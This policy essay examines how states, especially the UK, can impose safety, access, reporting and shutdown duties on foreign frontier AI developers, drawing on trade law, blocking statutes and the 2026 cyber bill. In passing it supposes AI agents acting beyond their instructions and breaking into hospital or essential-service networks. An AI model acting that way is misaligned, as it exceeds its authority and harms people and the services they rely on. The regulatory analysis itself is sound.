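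A broader Chinese regulation had taken effect in April. When officials decide whether a foreign measure is improper, they must consider whether the foreign state has an "appropriate nexus" with the conduct, as Reed Smith explains. They must also consider harm to China's interests and any other factor they find relevant, so they may still find a law with a clear local link improper. They can forbid anyone to help carry out the measure. They can also put foreign organisations that promote it on a "Malicious Entity List", freeze their assets in China and bar them from trade. A Chinese company that suffers losses because someone complied with the measure can sue for compensation.

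The first use of this regulation is the closest precedent for AI, because it involved a request for information. The European Commission was investigating whether Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, had received subsidies that distorted competition in the EU. The Commission reportedly required Chinese banks to disclose extensive information held in China. On 15 May China forbade cooperation with the investigation. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes the ban as covering people and entities within China, but Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) notes that it forbids any organisation or individual to assist the investigation. If the ban also applies outside China, an auditor in Paris who helped the Commission could break Chinese law.

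Neither Chinese order concerned AI, but Beijing could treat a European demand for DeepSeek's training records in the same way. DeepSeek would then be on the EU market but legally unable to answer the EU's questions. A drafter can prepare for this by making the evidence a condition of sale, so that the regulator can refuse the model without obtaining the records from China.

### When a developer cannot obey both laws

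Most differences between two countries' laws do not put a company in this position, which arises when one state forbids what the other requires. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), British insurers argued that American antitrust law should not apply to conduct that British law allowed. The US Supreme Court found no conflict, because British law did not require the conduct and the insurers could obey both laws. Likewise, a European duty to test a model does not conflict with American law merely because the United States has no such duty.

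Suppose the Commission suspects that an American model can break into hospital networks and asks for access to test it under the AI Act. The US Commerce Department, however, has ordered the developer to get a licence before it gives any foreigner access, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. The developer then has four options:

- It can give the Commission access and risk prosecution at home, where a wilful export violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.
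- It can refuse and risk a European fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.
- It can apply for a licence and ask the Commission to wait, but the model may stay on the market untested in the meantime.
- It can offer a substitute, such as results from an American evaluator, which the Commission would have to trust without running the tests itself.

The developer would probably obey its home state, which can jail its executives. European companies made a similar choice when they followed American sanctions on Iran despite their own governments' blocking statute.

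A law could give a developer ten days to identify the foreign law that prevents it from answering a request, apply for permission to answer, and propose another way to provide the evidence. The regulator could suspend fines while the home state decides whether to grant permission. But it should still be able to stop the sale of a model it suspects is dangerous, because otherwise a developer with something to hide would benefit from a home-state ban on disclosure. If a company cites foreign law against every request but has never applied for permission to answer, it is probably using the conflict as an excuse.

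Comity, the practice of showing restraint out of respect for other states' interests, can also prevent some conflicts, though it is mostly a habit of courts and regulators rather than a binding rule. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over evidence did not stop American courts from ordering companies to produce it. But the Court also approved a list of factors for judges to weigh, including how important and specific the request is, where the information originated, whether another source exists, and each state's interests.

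An AI regulator can consider the same factors before it sends a request. It might ask for the results of three named tests instead of "all documents about safety", and ask the home state's regulator for help before demanding records from abroad. These steps won't satisfy a government that opposes the whole law, but they give a court less reason to side with the company.

### What trade law requires

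An AI model offered over the internet is probably a service, so the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services applies to it. The agreement's national treatment obligation requires a state to treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than its own in sectors where it has made commitments. A rule can break this obligation without mentioning nationality if it shifts competition in favour of local companies.

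A European compute threshold might cover every American frontier developer but sit just above Mistral's largest model. The EU could defend it with technical evidence that the danger begins at that level, but this would be harder if a minister had promised that the threshold would protect Mistral. In a trade complaint against Britain, the United States could cite Caputo and colleagues' point that a frontier AI bill would spare domestic start-ups.

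The agreement also bars a state from treating suppliers from one WTO member worse than those from another. A state may still recognise another country's supervision, but it must give other members an adequate chance to show that theirs is equivalent. A club of states that recognised one another's supervision but refused to consider China's could break this rule.

Exceptions in trade agreements allow measures necessary to protect public order, health or safety, as long as the state doesn't apply them in an arbitrary or discriminatory way. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that American bans on online gambling protected public morals. The United States still lost part of the case because it had not shown that it applied the bans equally to domestic companies that took bets on horse races. An AI law that exempts a local developer could fail for the same reason, even if its purpose is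 legitimate.

A separate exception for essential security interests gives governments more discretion but applies only in certain situations, such as an emergency in international relations. A WTO panel held in 2019 that it could review whether such an emergency existed, but the United States maintains that each state decides this for itself. The safety exception fits most frontier safety duties better.

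Some trade agreements also protect source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars members from demanding source code as a condition of sale, but lets a regulator require it for a specific investigation or inspection. Drafters in a country with a similar agreement should limit the power to demand code to those uses.

Complying with trade law won't stop a determined government from retaliating. The WTO has had no working appeal body since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges, so a losing state can leave a case unresolved by appealing. Compliance mainly helps the regulating state win support from other governments and justify its own response to a tariff.

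### Design choices that lower the risk

Equal treatment is the easiest choice to justify, because it is a legal duty in many sectors and a country with few frontier developers gives up little by adopting it. The gambling case shows that it helps before a tribunal, but there is less evidence that it helps politically. In Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025), Greer says that the 2025 trade deal between the United States and the EU contains language against discrimination. The two sides still disagree about whether the EU's digital rules discriminate.

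The EU's emissions scheme for airlines is the best evidence for a narrow trigger. In 2012, China told its airlines not to take part without permission, and Congress gave the American transport secretary the power to forbid American airlines to comply. The EU then limited the scheme to flights within Europe, and the secretary never used the power. The scheme survived, but without most of the long-haul flights it was meant to cover. Limiting an AI law to models on the local market would leave out internal models, which could be a similar loss.

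Notice and consultation have a mixed record. A 1991 agreement commits American and European competition authorities to notify each other of cases that affect the other's important interests. It has made cooperation routine, but in 2001 the Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell after American authorities had cleared it. ITIF reports that in April 2026 Greer said the United States was holding talks with the Commission on the DMA "really for the first time ever". By July he was demanding a "ceasefire" before any real dialogue. Consultation can clear up misunderstandings, such as whether a request covers trade secrets, but it helps less when both governments understand the rule and disagree about it.

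Acting with other states has the strongest precedent. The United States had prepared tariffs against Austria, Britain, France, Italy and Spain over their digital taxes. It dropped them in 2021, after more than 130 countries had agreed on a plan to tax large multinationals. The five could keep their taxes until the plan took effect. Joint action held off the tariffs for more than three years, but the plan stalled, and in February 2025 Trump told the US Trade Representative to consider renewing the investigations into the taxes.

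A state regulating AI has several possible partners. The Korea Times (2026) reports that Greer told Congress he hoped for "outcomes" from South Korea, Australia and the EU on digital rules, so all three have a reason to coordinate. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) recommends that the EU work with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan on a common approach. This recommendation is not evidence that such a group would hold together, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the think tank's members that supported the project.

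Cooperation with the US federal government looks harder. *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026) finds that the two sides are moving closer on AI governance but that distrust keeps them from working together. A government can still copy California's wording, which would make its law harder to portray as anti-American. The current administration may still object, since the Justice Department has also joined xAI's suit against Colorado.

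## A worked case: the United Kingdom from 2024 to 2026

The United Kingdom has faced most of the choices described so far. It has a respected public body for testing frontier models, a market that makes up around 3% of the world economy, and no leading developer under British control. In 2024 its government promised binding rules for the most powerful models. By early December 2026 it had passed none, though a cyber security bill was close to giving it some powers over foreign developers.

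### What Britain has to bargain with

Britain's main asset is the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023. It has more than 100 technical staff, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the AI minister (Narayan, 2026). Developers have some reason to cooperate, because the institute's experts find flaws in their models at no charge. In 2025 the government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither is legally binding.

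The institute has always needed the developers' consent. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, several leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that by mid-2024 a committee of MPs had found that the institute couldn't get some developers' models. The MPs asked the next government to name any company that had refused.

Since September 2026 the institute has also needed the White House's consent for access, which was interrupted for 17 days by a White House request to developers. A British statute could punish a developer that refuses access, but it couldn't make the American government allow that access.

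Google DeepMind is a partial exception to the claim that Britain has no developer of its own. It builds Google's Gemini models and has its headquarters in London, but Google has owned it since 2014. Britain can set rules for the work done in London and enforce them by searching offices, questioning staff or seizing records. It could therefore regulate internal deployment at DeepMind directly, which it can't do at a laboratory in San Francisco.

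DeepMind's American parent company still decides where to train its models and when to release them, and it could move sensitive work to California. A law that covered only British laboratories would give it a reason to do so, and would not apply to its main rivals. DeepMind is probably most useful to Britain as a place to test whether a rule is workable before applying it to every AI company that sells in the country.

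### Two years without an AI bill

Before the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. After Labour won, the new government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for the parliamentary session, that it would seek to establish suitable legislation, but it named no bill. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. A month later, Caputo and colleagues advised on the bill's international reach.

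The bill never appeared. By February 2025 ministers had delayed it, reportedly to align with the new Trump administration. That summer they talked of a broader bill that would also cover copyright and take longer. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill.

A month later, British users lost Anthropic's newest models when the US government restricted foreign access. This strengthened the case for legislation by showing how little say Britain had over products it relied on, but also the case against it, by giving ministers a reason not to annoy the US government and the companies that supplied those products.

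By September, ministers were exploring narrower powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). On 12 October Narayan announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. He also said the government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to protect essential services.

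Amending an existing bill is much faster than starting a new one. The government proposed its AI clause on 19 October, and five weeks later the House of Commons was considering changes made by the Lords. But that speed depended on the luck of having a suitable bill to amend. The cyber bill had been in development for more than five years, as Martin (2026) notes in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

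The shortcut also limits what the law can cover, because an amendment must be relevant to the bill's subject. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) concerns computer systems "used or relied on in connection with the carrying on of essential activities". That description fits a model that shuts down a power station but probably not one that helps someone make a biological weapon, although that was among the dangers that first led governments to consider frontier AI laws.

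### How a foreign developer could become a critical supplier

The cyber bill updates 2018 rules for services such as energy, transport, water and health care, and for some digital companies. It extends them to data centres, firms that manage other companies' computer systems, and "critical suppliers". The UK government says regulators will be able to impose mandatory cyber requirements on suppliers by designating them as critical.

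As introduced in November 2025, the bill let a regulator designate a company that supplies an essential service directly and relies on computer systems to do so. The regulator also had to think that an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the service, with a significant impact on the economy or daily life. Smith argues that a model's developer could qualify if an energy company or data centre used the model or, if the model is open-weight, a product built on it.

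The ordinary test for critical suppliers seems narrower than that. Three power companies that use AI to balance supply and demand show the difference:

- One pays an American developer for access to its model over the internet. The developer supplies the company directly, and a failure of its servers could disrupt the company's work, so a regulator could designate it.
- Another buys software from a firm in Leeds, which sends requests to the same American model. The Leeds firm is the direct supplier, and the developer is one step removed.
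- The last downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own machines. It is doubtful that publishing a file counts as direct supply. A failure at the developer's offices also wouldn't affect the copy in Britain.

Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones tried to cover the middle case. Their proposal in the UK Parliament's *Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* would have included companies that supply an essential service through intermediaries, if the service materially depends on them. A drafter who wants to cover AI developers should include such wording, because many businesses use AI that is built into another company's product.

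The test also suits system failures better than misuse, because it is based on what would happen if the supplier's systems failed. That is appropriate for a cloud company, but a model can be dangerous while its developer's systems work perfectly. For example, a criminal could use the model to find a way into a hospital's computer systems, even if the hospital is not a customer of the developer.

### What ministers could demand

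The amendment of 19 October goes beyond the ordinary rules for critical suppliers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a fairly modest purpose, which is to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith, who opposes the clause, describes the powers as very broad. She says the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that don't comply.

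Both descriptions can be accurate, because an investigator who wants to know why an agent broke into a network may well need the developer's logs and a copy of the model to test. British officials can't inspect a foreign laboratory without consent, so the useful powers over most developers are those to demand documents and remote access to the model.

The bill would also raise the maximum fine for serious breaches from £17 million to the greater of £17 million or 4% of global turnover, according to Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. If the same limit applied to the AI rules, a developer with a turnover of £15 billion could be fined up to £600 million. The EU's limit for a model provider of that size would be £450 million.

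The higher figure gives Britain less leverage than it appears to. A developer that earns 3% of its revenue in Britain would lose more from one maximum fine than it earns there in a year, so it might leave the country instead of paying.

The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill passes, the AI powers will need secondary legislation (detailed regulations made by ministers under an act), and the government has said it will consult industry first. A foreign developer is therefore unlikely to receive a binding demand under the clause for some time.

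### Banning a supplier without naming it

A separate set of amendments, published on 24 August, would let ministers act through a foreign company's British customers instead of on the company directly. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that a senior minister could order companies in critical sectors, on national security grounds, to stop buying from a supplier. The minister could also restrict the use of the supplier's products, or have them modified, disabled or removed.

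This power is modelled on the 2021 law under which Britain ordered the removal of the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks. The power suits open-weight models quite well. Britain can't make a Chinese developer withdraw a file that thousands of people have copied, but it could order a water company to delete its own copy. If the company refused, Britain could enforce the order because the company's managers and assets are in the country.

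The new version is more secretive than the Huawei law. Ministers would not have to publicly designate the supplier a security risk or send it a copy of the order. They would have to announce that they had issued an order and to whom, but they could withhold the supplier's name and forbid the customer to discuss it. On national security grounds, they could also deny the supplier and the customer the usual chance to respond.

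Secrecy makes less sense for a flaw in a widely used AI model than for a discovery that Britain needs to hide from a hostile state. Other hospitals would go on using the same model without knowing that the government had found it too dangerous for a neighbouring one. The supplier couldn't fix a fault it hadn't heard about, and a developer that learned of the ban from a lost contract would have good reason to complain to its home government.

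Each year, Parliament would receive the number of orders issued, the sectors affected, and the number of orders that ministers had later changed or withdrawn. A drafter copying this power could add a duty to give an independent reviewer the supplier's name and the evidence in every case. The power should also have a separate procedure for safety faults, in which the developer normally hears of the problem first.

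### The objection to the October clause

Smith's main complaint is that the government's AI clause would get too little scrutiny. The government proposed it at the last stage where substantial amendments were possible, and she expected the debate on the following Monday to be the only real chance to examine it. MPs did consider the Lords' amendments a month later, so Parliament had somewhat more opportunity than she predicted. But MPs had no chance to question expert witnesses about the clause, as a committee of MPs normally does with a new bill.

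Leaving the details to regulations adds to the problem. Parliament can approve or reject regulations but generally can't amend them, and the Commons last rejected a set in 1979. If the act doesn't limit which developers ministers can regulate or what ministers can demand of them, MPs are unlikely to add those limits later.

She also warns that Britain depends on foreign models, which are as useful for repairing security flaws as for exploiting them. If developers delay British releases to avoid inspection, defenders in Britain may have older models than attackers. The risk is real, but past delays seem to have come mostly from data protection law, and a demand for information after an incident wouldn't hold up a release.

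The government answers that Britain needs to understand these systems for itself. Narayan told MPs that it "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own products, and that agents may act beyond their instructions. This is a good argument for having the power, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about how much discretion ministers should have. Consultation on the regulations will resolve that only if ministers accept limits. The act could at least allow inspections only when an incident is suspected, and require a written explanation and a right of appeal.

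### Ten gaps that the Commons committee found

Six days before the Commons debate, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described problems that a cyber bill would leave unsolved. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The committee praises the AI Security Institute but points out that it isn't a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if the institute and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

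The committee also observes that companies headquartered in the United States and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach", develop most of the leading models. The committee is right about enforcement, but Parliament can lawfully set conditions for most of these companies because they sell in Britain. How much it can achieve without help from other governments varies a good deal between the ten gaps.

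| Gap | How far Britain could fill it alone |
|---|---|
| No definition of harms and acceptable risks | Completely, since Parliament only has to decide |
| No statutory power to get access to models | Partly: it can penalise a seller that refuses, but the developer has to open the model |
| No independent check of safety claims | Mostly, as a condition of sale |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Only for work done in Britain, such as DeepMind's, unless a condition of sale reaches back |
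| No safety evidence before release | Mostly, for models sold in Britain |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Mostly, for developers with British customers |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | Partly: it can stop British firms from using or hosting the model |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Hardly at all for weights published abroad |
| Poor routes to compensation | Mostly, though victims may need a foreign court to collect |
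| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Only for people who work in Britain |

The cyber bill could help with access, incident reporting and stopping a model's use, but only for essential services. It doesn't cover compensation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm. A hospital that has accepted liability by contract may have to compensate a patient for a fault that only the developer could have found.

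The Commons committee wants a general duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower laws, digital rights and criminal penalties for misuse. It has also asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure an international convention on AI safety. A convention could help with the gaps Britain can't fill alone, especially containment and open release, but only if the United States and China joined.

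### Comparing the means

The means available to a state in Britain's position differ more in leverage and speed than in legality. The entries in this table are rough judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections and assume that the state's market stays at about 3% of the world economy.

| Means | Legal footing | Leverage | Cost to Britain | Speed | Risk of reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
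| Duties on any developer whose model could seriously harm Britain | Effects doctrine, disputed at the edges | Low for companies with nothing in Britain | Diplomatic friction | Years | High |
| Conditions on sales in Britain | Strong | Moderate | Some models may arrive late or never | About two years | Moderate |
| Duties on critical suppliers | Strong where supply is direct | Moderate | Some suppliers may withdraw | Months, once the bill passes | Moderate |
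| Orders to British customers and cloud companies | Very strong | High in Britain, none abroad | High if a hospital depends on the model | Days, once the power exists | Moderate |
| Export controls | Strong for British goods and technology | Low | Lost sales | Months | High |
| Voluntary testing | Needs no new power | Low if a developer refuses | The institute's budget | Already running | Low |
| Reliance on foreign regulators | Strong | Depends on the home state | Low, but less independence | Months to years | Low |
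| Rules that companies apply worldwide | Strong | Low unless the rule is cheap to follow | Low | About two years | Low |
| A law for others to copy | Strong | None over the result | Low | Years | Low |

Export controls rank low even though Britain has one important supplier. Arm, based in Cambridge, designs processors that many AI data centres use alongside their main AI chips. If Britain restricted exports of Arm's designs, a developer could switch to processors of another design, and Britain would damage one of its most successful technology companies.

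The order of the other means depends on the aim:

| Aim | First choice | Second choice | Least useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident information | A reporting duty for developers that sell in Britain | Agreements to receive reports made to other governments | Orders to British customers |
| Testing before release | Voluntary access, protected by an agreement with Washington | Conditions of sale for developers that refuse | Orders to British customers |
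| Power to stop a model | Orders to British customers and cloud companies | Suspension of sales by the developer | A law for others to copy |

The case for binding rules is strongest for **incident information**. Reporting incidents places little burden on a developer, doesn't delay a release, and closely resembles what California, New York and Illinois already require or soon will. Few companies would leave the British market over a reporting requirement, and the American government would struggle to portray it as discriminatory.

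The cyber bill already provides part of this. Business Quarter reports that regulated organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. They would have to report significant security breaches even if the service kept running, so a British hospital would have to report a break-in to its network by an AI agent that hurt nobody. The American laws mostly leave out incidents of this kind.

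But the hospital may not realise that the intruder was an AI agent, or know which model it was using. The developer is more likely to know, so it needs its own duty to report. For companies that don't sell in Britain, officials could ask New York for reports, because New York law lets the state share them with other governmental entities.

Britain should be careful about how it shares what it learns. The government plans to limit international sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. That would leave out Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, which all work with Britain in the international network of AI institutes.

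**Testing before release** depends much more on goodwill. The institute needs an unreleased model, preferably with its safeguards switched off, and engineers who will explain how the model works. A company that cooperates only because the law requires it can comply and still send the model just two days before launch. Voluntary access has produced real tests, and Britain could lose that access if a law damages its relationship with the companies.

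Voluntary access has also failed twice, once because developers refused and once because the White House intervened. Making access a condition of sale would help with the refusals if it gave the institute a fixed period, such as three weeks, to test each model before its British release. This would change little for developers that already cooperate.

The condition would not stop an American order to withhold a model, and might leave British users without the product while the two governments argued. Britain therefore needs a written agreement with Washington that protects the institute's access or at least promises notice before any interruption. Officials can check whether the arrangement is working by comparing how many frontier models came out in Britain each year with how many the institute tested before release, and for how long. If the number tested falls, the institute is losing access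 even if no company has formally refused.

**The power to stop a model** changes the order most, because it depends less on foreign cooperation than on control over British firms. Orders to customers and cloud companies can take effect within days without the developer's consent. The August amendments would give ministers much of this power in critical sectors, but only for national security. A general safety law would need to extend it to ordinary businesses.

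*Alex Sobel's amendment*, proposed by the Labour backbencher, would go further. It would let ministers take last-resort powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency. Such an order would stop a dangerous model running in Slough, but not one running in Virginia. Shutting down a whole data centre could also cut off hospitals and banks that had nothing to do with the emergency.

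If an AI agent attacks Britain from American servers, the fastest remedy may be to call the developer or an American official who can order a shutdown. Britain should agree in advance who will answer that call at night, and rehearse the call with the companies.
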